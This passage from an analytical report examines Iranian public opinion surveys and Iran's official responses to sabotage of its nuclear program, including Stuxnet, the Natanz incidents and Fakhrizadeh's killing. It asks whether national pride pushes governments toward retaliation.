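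These ratings may understate how much support Iran's leaders lost. The Supreme Leader, not the president, commands the armed forces, and people may have held him responsible. Iran had also fired its missiles by the time of the interviews, which may have satisfied people angry about its earlier restraint. Gallagher and colleagues see signs of a rally effect in the results, such as widespread praise for how the government kept food and fuel available during the war. A rally would hide an earlier loss of support. But Pezeshkian's rating was no higher than in his first months in office, so any rally at most offset a loss of support.

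Three months after foreign aircraft bombed the capital, fewer than 2% of respondents named war or the threat of war as the country's most important problem, while 27% named inflation. People who think the government should have retaliated in 2024 can still judge it by food prices.

One result concerns the other half of the model, the humiliation of admitting an attack. Israel had killed nuclear scientists and senior commanders during the war, with help from agents inside Iran. Yet 80% of respondents called their government's efforts to find and stop enemy spies at least somewhat successful. Either they did not blame the security services for the infiltration, or they did not want to criticize them to a stranger on the telephone. Some criticism did come indirectly, as 53% thought that Israel had seen an opening because the services were so busy with matters such as women's headscarves.

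### What people told GAMAAN

GAMAAN's first survey after the June war overlapped with CISSM's. Its report, *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), covers 30,372 people inside Iran who answered between 24 and 28 September 2025. In this sample, 44% blamed their own government for starting the war, 33% blamed Israel and 16% blamed both equally. Half thought Israel had achieved its objectives, and 16% thought Iran had been the more successful side.

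Civilian casualties had deeply upset 73% of the survey's respondents, direct attacks on Iranian territory 46% and the killing of nuclear scientists 30%. The destruction of nuclear facilities had upset 22%, slightly fewer than the attack on Evin prison had. The prison, in Tehran, holds many political prisoners.

This survey is the most direct evidence available on whether people in an attacked country grieve for a prized technology program, and most respondents did not. They minded the deaths and the violation of their territory much more. Sabotage that ruined machines without killing anyone would give them neither grievance, except that foreigners had got in.

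GAMAAN's *Emotions Experienced During the 12-Day War* reports that 42% of respondents had felt anger at the Islamic Republic, 38% worry about the future and 30% anger at Israel. The survey's list of emotions also included hope, fear, grief and helplessness, but not pride, shame or humiliation. People who had felt any of those last three could only choose "other emotions", an answer given by 8% of all respondents.

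*Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports the second survey, of 31,450 people, conducted between 20 and 27 June 2026, after the protests, the killings and the 39-day war. About 60% agreed that they had been pleased by the weakening of the Islamic Republic during the war, and 24% disagreed. Over the previous nine months, opposition to building nuclear weapons had risen from 49% to 59%, and support had fallen from 36% to 27%. Respondents split evenly, at about 42% each, over whether the American and Israeli attack was aggression against Iran.

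Of these respondents, 94% agreed with "Long live Iran", the highest share for any of the thirteen slogans that Maleki tested. But 66% opposed "No compromise, no surrender; fight the United States", and only 19% preferred the country's official flag to the alternatives. Pride in the nation was separate from loyalty to the state among these respondents, who did not see an attack on the state's projects as an attack on the nation. In the September survey, 63% had said that the war was between Israel and the Islamic Republic and did not involve the Iranian people.

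The claim that pride makes restraint difficult depends on citizens regarding the program as their own, but many of GAMAAN's respondents apparently thought it belonged to their rulers.

### Why the results differ

| | CISSM, September–October 2025 | GAMAAN, September 2025 | GAMAAN, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For nuclear weapons | 51% | 36% | 27% |
| Against nuclear weapons | 47% | 49% | 59% |
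| Missile program | 81% call it very important | 46% say it has made Iran more secure | 38% say it has made Iran more secure |
| Ending enrichment | 75% call a permanent end unacceptable | 36% oppose stopping to prevent another war | — |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. CISSM asked people to choose between nuclear weapons and power, power only, and neither. GAMAAN asked whether they agreed that Iran should build nuclear weapons and offered "no opinion", which 15% chose. Without the undecided, support for weapons is 52% in CISSM's survey and 43% in GAMAAN's, which narrows the gap from 15 points to about 10. On enrichment, CISSM asked about an American demand that Iran end it permanently. GAMAAN's question, as reported in *Attitudes on Foreign and Military Policies Related to the War*, presented stopping as a way "to prevent another war" and didn't mention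 permanence or the United States. Someone could therefore reject the American demand but still support stopping enrichment to prevent a war.

The rest of the gap has to do with who answered, and how freely.

CISSM reaches households with a landline and does not weight its results. About 40% of its respondents were university students or graduates, compared with 26% of literate people aged 15 and over in the labor force survey that GAMAAN uses as its benchmark. The two groups are not identical, since CISSM interviews only adults, but its sample was probably better educated than the population. Half of the people it tried to interview took part, and the most frightened may have been among those who did not.

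People who did take part had reason to be careful. Their landline numbers were tied to addresses, and Iran International's *Survey finds Iranians believe Israel won June war, support US talks* (2025) quotes the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Iran, Mai Sato, as saying that the government had stepped up repression after the June war, with hundreds of executions. Gallagher and colleagues tried to measure how this caution affected answers with a list experiment. They read half of the sample a list of four groups, such as neighbors and journalists, and asked only how many of them the person trusted. The other half heard the same list with "authorities of the Islamic Republic" added, so no one had to say whether they trusted the authorities. The first half trusted 1.35 groups on average and the second half 1.79, which implies that about 44% trusted the authorities. A second list gave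 46.5%. When interviewers asked directly, the figure was 52%.

Fear may therefore have added five to eight percentage points to the direct answers. This estimate is rough because each half of the sample had only about 500 people, and a list experiment of that size can easily be off by ten points in either direction. It also concerns trust in the authorities, not the nuclear program.

Another check suggests that fear does not explain the results on the nuclear program. CISSM asked whether people in Iran were generally afraid to voice political opinions. The 22% who said yes were very critical of the system, and only 6% of them said they trusted the authorities. Yet 60% of this group wanted to rebuild or expand the program, compared with 84% of the whole sample. It is also not obvious why a frightened person would claim to want nuclear weapons when the Supreme Leader had declared them un-Islamic.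 Fear could more easily explain the praise for the missiles and the spy-catchers.

GAMAAN's respondents can speak freely, but they decide for themselves whether to take part. The link to the questionnaire appears to people who use tools such as Psiphon, and 97% of the respondents in June 2026 came through Psiphon. Maleki says between 3 and 5 million people in Iran use it on a given day, which is less than a tenth of the roughly 56 million literate Iranians aged 15 and over to whom he applies the results. Of those who answered, 77% were men, 68% had been to university and 95% lived in towns. Only 8% were under 30, while the true share is 28%.

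Weighting corrects for these differences by counting some people's answers more than others'. A rural woman's answers count for far more than those of a male graduate from Tehran, so the 31,450 respondents provide only as much information as a random sample of about 6,200. A sample of that size would still be large enough, but weighting assumes that a rural woman who uses Psiphon and chooses to fill in a long political questionnaire thinks like the rural women who don't. GAMAAN weights by age, sex, education, province and type of settlement, which would not correct for the error if the people who answer are less religious, or angrier at the government, than others in the same groups.

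To test his sample, Maleki repeated some questions that the World Values Survey, an international research project, had asked Iranians face to face in 2020. On ordinary matters the answers agree closely; for example, work was very important to 78% in both surveys. But religion was very important to 69% in the World Values Survey and to 22% in GAMAAN's. GAMAAN attributes the gap to Iranians hiding their lack of faith from interviewers, but it could also be that religious people seldom answer GAMAAN's surveys. Both are probably true to some extent, and the surveys were six years apart. The second possibility matters for the nuclear results, because in CISSM's survey the people who wanted religion to have the most influence on policy were by far the most likely to think that Islam permits the bomb.

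Another of his figures suggests that his sample included too many opponents of the government. A quarter of respondents said they had joined the January protests, which would mean about 14 million people, but Maleki cites assessments that put turnout on the peak days at several million. Some people attended on other days, and he counts a brief appearance in the street as taking part, so the numbers can be reconciled, though with difficulty.

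The disagreement between CISSM and GAMAAN predates both wars. CISSM (2025) reported that in October 2024 about three-quarters of Iranians expected their constitution and political system to be much the same in ten years. In GAMAAN's June 2024 survey, 60% wanted to replace the system, either by regime change or by a gradual transition. The surveys asked different questions, since people can expect a system to last without wanting it to, but each organization's later results fit its earlier ones. At a forum in Maryland on 5 March 2026, during the second war, Gallagher said that claims about what Iranians want "often say more about the preferences of the person making them", according to University of Maryland's *CISSM Forum Examines Iranian Public Opinion After the Twelve-Day War*. She called random samples the best way she knew to let Iranians speak for themselves. GAMAAN believes that conventional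 methods can't yield valid results in Iran.

The surveys were also taken at different times. Between CISSM's interviews and GAMAAN's second survey, the government killed protesters in large numbers, cut off the internet for 88 days and fought a second war. GAMAAN asked about nuclear weapons in identical words in both its surveys, so comparing them is a better guide to how opinion changed that year than any comparison with CISSM. Support fell nine points, which suggests that being attacked again did not make GAMAAN's respondents more attached to the program. But the effect of the bombs can't be separated from the effect of the killings, and the people who still used Psiphon after that year may differ from those who used it before.

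Neither survey reliably represents the opinion of all Iranians. CISSM's better shows how the whole population divides on the nuclear program, because its method gives government supporters a fair chance of being asked. GAMAAN's is more useful for learning what opponents of the government feel but would not say on the telephone. In June 2026, 76% of GAMAAN's respondents were worried about prices and 18% about the return of war. CISSM's respondents had also put the economy far ahead of any foreign threat.

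### Official polls

Iranian institutions have published their own figures. The state broadcaster, IRIB, reported that 77% of Iranians were proud of the country's retaliation. In 2026 its English-language channel, Press TV, cited a University of Tehran poll in which nearly two-thirds of respondents were proud of Iran's position in the world and 59% said that Iran had won the war. Shafaqna, a Shia news agency, quoted an economist at the University of Qom who found that 62.5% expected final victory within six months.

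IRIB belongs to the state whose missiles it was asking about, and a person who tells a state pollster that he is ashamed of the Revolutionary Guards takes a risk. The figures are therefore evidence of what the government wanted people to believe about the national mood. A government that publishes a poll on pride in retaliation presumably thinks that retaliation needs or deserves public approval. IRIB's figure also concerns pride in retaliation, not in the nuclear program, and the two could easily diverge, as support for missiles and for the nuclear program did in CISSM's survey.

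Some of the opinions reported in these polls may be genuine. CISSM found that an even larger majority, 90%, called the missile attacks of June 2025 successful, although that is not the same as being proud of them. The claim that Iran won the second war also had support in Israel, where 92% of respondents in a Hebrew University poll of 3,644 people in June 2026, reported by Dawn, said that Iran had won or had gained more from the conflict. In the same month, 68% of GAMAAN's respondents thought that the agreement that ended the war did not serve the Iranian people.

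### The program as a sacred value

Averages can hide a minority who would refuse to bargain over the program. Psychologists call something a sacred value if a person refuses to trade it for any material benefit. In 2009, Morteza Dehghani and his colleagues began asking whether Iran's nuclear program had become a sacred value for some Iranians.

Their first study asked only 72 young Iranian graduates about giving up the program, according to a *Newsweek* column reprinted by Irtiqa (2010), a blog on science and religion. Of these, 22% said this definitely needed to happen, 15% did not object, and 52% would accept it if the benefits were great enough. The remaining 11%, or eight people, said it should not happen however great the benefits were. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010) criticized the column for inferring a barrier to diplomacy from so few answers,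 and for relying on a question that did not distinguish nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, placed experiments inside a survey of 1,997 Iranians. In the first experiment, 1,418 people read about a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear energy program. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about the deal alone, the deal with a material reward added, or the deal with a penalty for refusing it. Among the minority who treated the program as sacred, both the reward and the penalty made people angrier and less willing to approve the deal. The researchers found this backfire effect for nuclear energy but not for nuclear weapons.

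The sample was again far from representative. In the first experiment, 83% of participants were men, three-quarters had a university degree, and only 56% lived in Iran. So the study gives good evidence that such a minority exists and behaves differently, but a poor estimate of its size. The researchers describe the minority as small but politically significant.

The researchers noted that Iranian officials had deliberately linked the dispute to the nationalization of Iran's oil in the early 1950s, when foreign powers had also tried to stop the country from controlling its own resources. Officials had thus taught people to prize a right that outsiders wanted to take away, which would explain why the attachment was to energy and not weapons. That fits CISSM's finding in 2025 that 75% thought a permanent end to enrichment unacceptable even in return for the lifting of sanctions, while 47% did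 not want the bomb. Only 20% said that it could be acceptable depending on the rest of the agreement, the middle answer that half of the 72 graduates had chosen in 2009. People who reject an enemy's demand three months after a war may be bargaining, or may doubt that the enemy will keep its word, and 71% had little or no confidence that the United States would. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that the program had become sacred to three-quarters of Iranians.

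The study applies to sabotage only by analogy. A foreign state that wrecks a program penalizes the country for having it, and the experiment suggests that this would make the people most devoted to the program more determined to keep it. None of them were asked whether they wanted revenge. They were angry about a proposed deal, and an angry person might be satisfied once the centrifuges were running again.

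Offending a minority of this kind could still hurt a government out of proportion to the minority's size. In June 2026 about 9% of GAMAAN's respondents identified themselves as supporters of the principles of the Islamic Revolution and the Supreme Leader, the group that Maleki calls principlists. Of the four political groups that Maleki compares, they were the only one in which a majority, 85%, thought that the government had handled the January protests rightly. Among reformists, who were about as numerous, 43% thought so. But 62% of the principlists thought that the agreement with the United States did not serve the Iranian people, and Maleki suspects that many saw it as a compromise with the country that had killed their leader. His survey does not show whether they are the people for whom the program is sacred. Still, a government with so few firm supporters can hardly risk offending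 them, and if they want a reprisal it has to listen to them, whatever the rest of the population prefers.

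## How governments have responded to sabotage

Iran's hard-liners called for retaliation after each of three attacks on the nuclear program in 2020 and 2021, but the government mostly put them off. It had been even quieter about an earlier attack by the Stuxnet computer worm. Yet Iran has publicly celebrated the program since 2006 on National Nuclear Technology Day, 9 April, when presidents show off new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. These four cases suggest that boasting about a program does not force a government to retaliate when someone damages it.

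| Event | First official account | Officials call it an attack | Main open response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered June 2010 | Infected staff computers, no damage | 29 November 2010 | None |
| Fire at Natanz, 2 July 2020 | An accident with little damage | 23 August 2020 | Promise of a bigger building |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, 27 November 2020 | An assassination | Same day | Law ordering 20% enrichment |
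| Blackout at Natanz, 11 April 2021 | A problem with the power supply | Same day | 60% enrichment |

### A worm and a fire

The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, until some of them broke. The United States and Israel allegedly built it, though neither has admitted this. Iran at first admitted only that the worm had reached computers belonging to employees of the Bushehr power station, according to eWeek. It also claimed to have caught the worm before it did any harm, according to CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges*.

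After months of government silence, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters on 29 November 2010 that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges." He did not name the Stuxnet worm or blame a particular country. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus* noted that UN inspectors had reported a temporary halt to most of Iran's enrichment the week before. A flat denial would have been hard to believe, and the government admitted little more than the inspectors' findings required. Ahmadinejad's word "limited" understated the damage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* connected the worm to Iran's removal of about 1,000 centrifuges around the start of that year.

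No campaign for reprisal like those of 2020 seems to have followed. Ahmadinejad was a hard-liner, and most of the people likely to demand revenge were his allies. On the day he spoke, bombs in Tehran also killed one nuclear scientist and wounded another, which gave Iranians a more serious reason for anger than broken machines.

Iran may have retaliated later without saying so. DFRLab's *What the Natanz explosion signaled to Iran's disinformation apparatus* (2020) argues that Stuxnet set off Iran's ambition for cyber espionage and sabotage abroad. American officials blamed Iran for attacks on the websites of American banks from 2011 and for wiping computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and Iran denied both. But foreign governments were also tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil in those years, which could also explain the choice of targets, so these attacks are weak evidence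 of revenge for Natanz.

Iran gradually changed its official account of the 2020 fire at Natanz. On 2 July an explosion wrecked a building where Iran made advanced centrifuges, and the atomic energy agency reported an accident with little damage. A day later, according to AFP's *Iran says identifies cause of nuclear 'accident'* (2020), the Supreme National Security Council, which usually decides nuclear policy, said it knew the cause but would withhold it because of "security concerns". By 5 July the agency had admitted serious damage. Seven weeks later it blamed sabotage, according to AFP's *Iran says 'sabotage' caused Natanz nuclear site blast* (2020), and in September it claimed that security officials had identified the culprits.

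When a government says it knows the cause but won't reveal it, the public learns that something is being hidden but not whom to blame. Conservative Iranian newspapers suspected Israel anyway. According to Al-Monitor, *Farhikhtegan* called it a prime suspect and warned that a failure to respond would be "a green light for larger operations". The head of the atomic energy agency briefed a parliamentary committee behind closed doors. In late July, according to Reuters' *Iran says foreign states may have carried out cyberattacks* (2020), the foreign ministry was still playing down any foreign role in that summer's fires but reserved the right to a proportionate response. Iran announced no reprisal, and the agency's spokesman promised to replace the building with a larger and better-equipped one.

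### A killing that people could see

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom American and Israeli officials identified as the head of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons, died in an ambush outside Tehran on 27 November 2020. The foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, pointed to Israel the same day. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, promised "definitive punishment", and President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would respond "in due course".

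*Kayhan*, the most hard-line newspaper, wanted strikes on the Israeli port of Haifa if Israel proved to be responsible, according to The Iran Primer, a United States Institute of Peace reference site. *Vatan-e Emrooz* ran the headline "If we don't strike, they will strike", which protesters outside Rouhani's office used as a slogan, *Yeni Şafak* reported. Reformist and centrist papers wanted Iran to honor Fakhrizadeh by continuing his research instead. The government had reason to wait, since it wanted to avoid a war with Donald Trump in his last weeks in office and keep open the chance of sanctions relief from Joe Biden. Its spokesman warned against falling into a "trap".

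Iran did not strike Haifa after Fakhrizadeh was killed. When hard-liners wanted revenge for a later killing, hard-line seminary students in Qom were still asking why the "severe revenge" for Fakhrizadeh had never come, according to the Stimson Center's *Assassination of Quds Force General Stirs Right Wing Anger in Iran*.

The same president and the same conservative parliament faced both the Natanz fire and the killing of Fakhrizadeh within five months. State television had shown off Natanz for years, but the government had kept Fakhrizadeh out of sight, and many Iranians learned who he was only when he died. If pride in the program produced the demand for revenge, the fire should have caused more trouble than the killing, but it caused much less. People seem to mind deaths more than damaged machines, as the surveys from 2025 also suggest. The reaction to the killing may also have been stronger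 because an ambush on a public road is hard to pass off as an accident, and because Biden's election had just reopened the argument over the nuclear deal when Fakhrizadeh was killed.

Hard-liners also argued mainly from deterrence. The "green light" and the *Vatan-e Emrooz* headline are both predictions that Iran will suffer further attacks if it stays passive. Wounded pride may still motivate such arguments, as it may influence Iranians' survey answers about the bomb.

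### The law on 20% enrichment

Anger over Fakhrizadeh's death led Iran's parliament to pass a bill on uranium enrichment. Two days after he died, lawmakers gave the bill "double urgency" status by 232 votes out of 246, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020). They passed it on 1 December, shouting "death to Israel", and the speaker, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said that the enemy would feel no remorse "unless we show a fierce reaction" (Deccan Herald's *Iran moves to increase uranium enrichment and bar nuclear inspectors*). The Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, approved the bill a day later after small changes.

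Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67%, and a bomb normally uses about 90%. Most of the work comes early, so uranium at 3.67% is closer to bomb grade than it looks. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, an enrichment plant has to remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, 965 to reach 20%, 988 to reach 60% and 992 to reach 90%.

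The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment* translates the law, which ordered Iran's atomic energy agency to start enriching uranium to 20% at once and to stockpile 120 kilograms a year, about half of what one bomb would need after further enrichment. The law also required at least 1,000 more advanced centrifuges within three months. If the other parties to the nuclear deal did not restore Iran's oil sales and banking within two months, the government would have to stop the extra inspections it allowed voluntarily. Officials who refused to comply faced criminal penalties.

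The law looks like a case of leaders giving in to pressure. Rouhani opposed it as harmful to diplomacy, and his government argued that it usurped the security council's authority, but Zarif promised to obey it. The Iran Times (2020) counted 251 votes in favor, close to 90% of the membership, and inferred that even many reformists felt they had to support it so soon after the killing. Rouhani had put off a reprisal, and within a week he lost much of his control over nuclear policy, a domestic loss that approval ratings would not measure.

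But Fakhrizadeh's killing did not create the bill. Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* judged that it had "likely accelerated" the legislation, and the bill's text is mostly about sanctions. According to Iran International, lawmakers argued that the 2015 deal had brought Iran nothing and even blamed it for the killing. They were using his death against a policy and a president they already disliked.

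The Washington Institute's *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, by Mehdi Khalaji, called the legislation as much theater as reality. He argued that parliament has little say in foreign policy and that in 2015 it had approved the nuclear deal in under 20 minutes once Khamenei told it to. He thought Khamenei was ignoring the calls for retaliation because he wanted sanctions relief. Khamenei did hold back, but the law had real effects. On 28 December the government adopted a bylaw that gave the atomic energy agency two months to report on what 20% enrichment would require, according to RFE/RL (2020). Iran began enriching to 20% a week later.

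Iran's government softened the law's inspection provisions. In February 2021 it agreed with the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, to keep some monitoring for up to three months, and furious lawmakers voted to refer the matter to the courts. That July, shortly before he left office, Rouhani complained that the law had denied his government the chance to end sanctions. He had a motive to blame parliament for his own failure, but his opponents could not easily deny that they had meant to constrain him.

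### The blackout and the move to 60%

On 9 April 2021, Iranian President Hassan Rouhani opened new advanced centrifuges at the Natanz nuclear plant in a ceremony on state television. Two days later, an explosion cut off the plant's power while thousands of centrifuges were spinning at high speed. Of all the attacks, this one embarrassed the government most because it came so soon after the ceremony.

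The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran to enrich uranium by 60% yet wants relief on sanctions* quotes *Kayhan*'s demands that Iran leave the talks in Vienna on reviving the nuclear deal, suspend all its nuclear commitments, retaliate against Israel, and dismantle the network of infiltrators at home. Iran stayed in the talks. Khamenei overruled the hard-liners who wanted the negotiators to come home, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran nuclear talks are moving ahead, despite Israeli attack*. The authorities named a suspected saboteur within a week. A missile hit an Israeli-owned cargo ship, and rockets landed at a base in Iraq that housed American contractors, but such incidents had been happening for months.

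After the 2021 blackout at its Natanz facility, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, which it had never done before. Rouhani told Israel that this was "a response to your malice" (AFP's *Iran says 60% enrichment response to Israel's 'nuclear terrorism'* (2021)). Abbas Araghchi, the chief negotiator, said that Iran needed the material for medical isotopes (Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*). Khamenei had already mentioned 60% in February, before the blackout. The Future Center for Advanced Research and Studies' *Deferred Precession* argues from this that Iran had been saving the step as a bargaining chip and used it early.

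Rouhani's speeches support the bargaining explanation. He accused Israel of trying to send Iran to Vienna empty-handed, and he offered to stop both 60% and 20% enrichment if the other side returned to the deal. The first batches of 60% uranium amounted to grams. *Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion* (2021), from JINSA, an American institute that favors a hard line on Iran, estimated that the blackout had added about two months to the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb. It also estimated that the new measures would not shorten that time much for the moment. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) later found that about half of the main types of centrifuge cascade in the plant appeared to have been destroyed. Iran was advertising progress while its production of low-enriched uranium had dropped by at least half.

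The announcement also helped Rouhani at home, because he could stay in the talks and still claim to have hit back. With a presidential election due in June, he accused his critics of fearing that a success in Vienna would help a centrist candidate, according to Iran International's *Rouhani Calls 60% Enrichment 'Answer To Evil-Doing'*. He boasted that Iran had cut off both of Israel's hands, one with new centrifuges and one with 60% enrichment. Pressure and bargaining both played a part in Iran's responses, but to different degrees. In December parliament forced the step on a reluctant president, while in April the leadership took a step it had already been considering and presented it as revenge.

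Wounded pride may have contributed to the choice. But Iran had already enriched to 20% in 2010, before Ahmadinejad admitted any sabotage, and had agreed to stop in an interim deal in 2013. Iran had long used advances in its program as a way to bargain, and didn't need an attack to prompt them.

Iranians argued as much about who had let the saboteurs in as about how to punish Israel. A hard-line lawmaker, Alireza Zakani, said that the country had become a "paradise for spies". Khabar Online, a news agency that supported Rouhani, mocked the Revolutionary Guards for making a television spy thriller while failing to catch real infiltrators. After Fakhrizadeh's death, a former commander of the Guards, Hossein Alaei, had likewise blamed weaknesses in Iran's own security services, according to JNS's *Iranian security officials call to clean house following intelligence failures*. In the illustrative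 model, admitting an attack on a prestigious project humiliates the government. In Iran, the humiliation fell partly on the Guards, whose supporters were among the loudest in demanding revenge, and Rouhani's side could use the admission against them. The political damage at home from disclosing an attack therefore depends on which faction was responsible for security.

### What advancing the program did to escalation

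Increasing uranium enrichment kills nobody, and a government can announce it within two days of an attack and offer to reverse it later. Israel did not have to respond at once. Enrichment was an attractive compromise for Iran's government, which was caught between hard-liners and a negotiation, and it probably helped to prevent a direct exchange of fire in 2021.

Iran did not hold back entirely by choice. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran was then unable to retaliate in kind inside Israel. Israeli media quickly credited Israel's intelligence service with the blackout, and The Dispatch's *Is Now Really the Time to Revive the Iran Nuclear Deal?* reported fears that without deniability Iran would feel cornered into retaliating. Iran still held back, which suggests that publicly attributing an attack does not by itself force a government to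 respond with violence.

Iran's response looked restrained in its first week, but its longer-term effect was worse. Iran never reversed the move to 60%, because the Vienna talks failed, and by June 2025 it had over 400 kilograms of the material. By the arithmetic above, that stockpile needed only about four more of the 992 removals that produce weapons-grade (90%) uranium. When Israel began bombing Iran that month, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the attack by claiming that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs. *Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020) had warned after the fire that sabotage could backfire. The sequence from sabotage to higher enrichment to open war supports that warning to some extent, although the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018 started the breaches, and Israel had opposed Iranian enrichment at any level for years.

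### Answering open attacks

Iran's government could not keep the American bombing of 22 June 2025 secret. *Who speaks for Iran?* (Sinaiee, 2025) reports that state television declared American bases in the region legitimate targets within hours. Hossein Shariatmadari, Khamenei's representative at *Kayhan*, called for missile strikes on the American fleet in Bahrain, while moderates warned of catastrophe.

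Iran retaliated cautiously the next day, giving notice before it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. Iran's security council said the Americans had used the same number of bombs. The attack killed nobody. Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours. Iran could tell its public that it had hit an American base while still showing Washington that it wanted to stop.

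Iran had never openly claimed a missile attack on American or Israeli territory or bases in response to earlier sabotage. The 2025 bombing probably led to one partly because it was so visible, but it also came during a larger conflict, in which Israel had been killing commanders and scientists for nine days and Iran was already firing at Israel. Parliament responded to the damage to the program much as it had in 2020. With the main plants wrecked, Iran could not announce higher enrichment, and on 25 June lawmakers voted to suspend cooperation with UN inspectors. Hard-liners then returned to an older target, attacking President Masoud Pezeshkian for remaining open to talks with Washington, as Bozorgmehr reported in the *Financial Times*.

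The fighting in 2026 has been far less controlled. Despite a ceasefire in April and an agreement in June, the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again in July. Iran International's *US strikes hit Iran's Chabahar maritime control tower* (2026) reports that American strikes on the southern port of Chabahar hit the tower three times in little more than a week. Qalibaf, who had demanded a "fierce reaction" in 2020, was by then the chief negotiator and defended the talks as one of two ways to protect the national interest. His change of role suggests that politicians' demands for revenge depend partly on whether they would have to carry it out.

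Lawmakers of the Paydari Front, the most hard-line faction, wanted to declare the agreement dead. Parliament removed two of the faction's members from senior posts on the national security committee, and the authorities summoned and warned others over their remarks. Nearly 100,000 people signed a petition within a day urging Paydari politicians to visit the southern towns under attack. According to a leaked government survey that disclosed no methodology, over 85% of Iranians were proud to be Iranian. The survey also found that about twice as many favored continuing negotiations as favored ending them and preparing for war.

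In a *Kayhan* commentary that July, which Iran International quotes, Alireza Mashouri wrote that enemies read restraint as "a lack of capability or will to respond". He wanted an end to "strategic patience", Iranian officials' name for their policy of delayed and limited reprisals. Even then, officials tried to play down the war in some places. A comedian from the south complained that they called the rockets landing there "projectiles", after using plainer words for those that hit Tehran.

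By 2 August the talks had not stopped the escalation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iranian attacks on American bases and allies had grown over the previous week and that Iran's leaders were largely united on continuing to fight. But Paydari wanted total victory, while Pezeshkian's and Qalibaf's supporters saw military pressure as a way to get a negotiated settlement.

This would be hard to attribute to pride in the nuclear program, because Iran was responding to the killing of its Supreme Leader, months of bombing and a blockade of its shipping. Iranians had also begun to dispute the program openly, and Iran International reported a fierce debate in Tehran after the president's son questioned enrichment.

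### Accidents and accusations

All of this depends on knowing which events were sabotage, and governments do not report that reliably. In 2020 Iran played down nearly all of the 19 other incidents listed in The Iran Primer's *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran*, mostly by blaming gas leaks and mechanical faults. Some of these explanations were surely true, since old transformers can catch fire without sabotage. When a blast lit up the sky near Tehran that June, however, the defense ministry attributed it to gas tanks at the Parchin military base, but satellite images showed that it happened at the Khojir missile plant.

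In August 2019 a rocket exploded on its launch pad at Iran's space center in Semnan province. The next day Trump posted a sharp aerial photograph of the damage, wrote that the United States "was not involved", and wished Iran luck in finding the cause. His denial suggested sabotage to people who might not have considered it, and there were grounds for suspicion, because American officials had reportedly tried to slip faulty parts into Iranian missiles. Iran's government spokesman blamed a technical fault and ruled out sabotage. Iran's telecommunications minister posted a picture of himself beside the satellite that some reports said had been lost, with a cheerful greeting to Trump. By ruling out sabotage, the government gave up an easy excuse for an embarrassing failure, but if foreign agents did cause the explosion, it also avoided having to answer an attack.

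Russian officials have excused failures by hinting at sabotage. Phobos-Grunt, a probe meant to bring back soil from a moon of Mars, got stuck in Earth orbit in November 2011 and fell into the Pacific two months later. Vladimir Popovkin, who ran the space agency, told *Izvestia* that he did not want to accuse anyone but that powerful means of interfering with spacecraft now existed. The official inquiry blamed a failure of the onboard computer, probably caused by cosmic radiation.

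In August 2018 the crew of the International Space Station found a hole about two millimeters wide in a docked Soyuz spacecraft. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, said that somebody had drilled it, perhaps in orbit. Russian newspapers then reported a theory that American astronauts had done it to get a sick colleague home early. In 2019 Rogozin said that Russia knew what had happened but would not disclose it, and Iran's security council said much the same about the Natanz fire. In 2021 the Russian state news agency TASS published an accusation similar to the one in the newspapers, which NASA rejected.

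Both hints moved suspicion away from the Russian space industry. Neither led to an official reprisal, and their vagueness probably helped, because the public can do little about an accusation that names no culprit. A proud government with a failed program may therefore have reason to invent sabotage as well as to hide it. If an AI developer hinted at foreign interference after an expensive model disappointed, outsiders would find the claim hard to check.

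### What is missing from the record

Four Iranian cases are too few to separate the effect of pride from other influences, and they are not independent. Khamenei was supreme leader throughout, Rouhani was president for three of them, and the memory of each attack affected the response to the next. Iran was also weaker than its attackers, so its restraint may reflect fear of Israel and the United States more than public indifference. Khamenei did not have to face voters, whereas a president or prime minister in a democracy might lose votes for the same restraint.

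There is also no good comparison with a program that nobody had boasted about. The closest is Syria's secret reactor, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in September 2007. Syria denied that it had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate, and Israel did not publicly confirm the attack until 2018. Syria's response fits the idea that governments find it easier to stay silent about programs they have not boasted about. But Syria was also hiding a suspected breach of its treaty obligations, which would have kept it quiet even if it had been proud of the reactor.

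Sabotage that stays hidden never enters the historical record, which may bias the record. In the illustrative model, more pride makes silence more attractive to a government when exposure is unlikely, and openness when exposure is likely. Known cases come disproportionately from situations where exposure was likely, because attackers leaked the story, inspectors counted the machines or satellites photographed the ruins. A historian who looked only at those cases would see pride pushing governments towards openness and would miss any proud governments that had kept the damage secret.

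## Survey experiments on national honor and backing down

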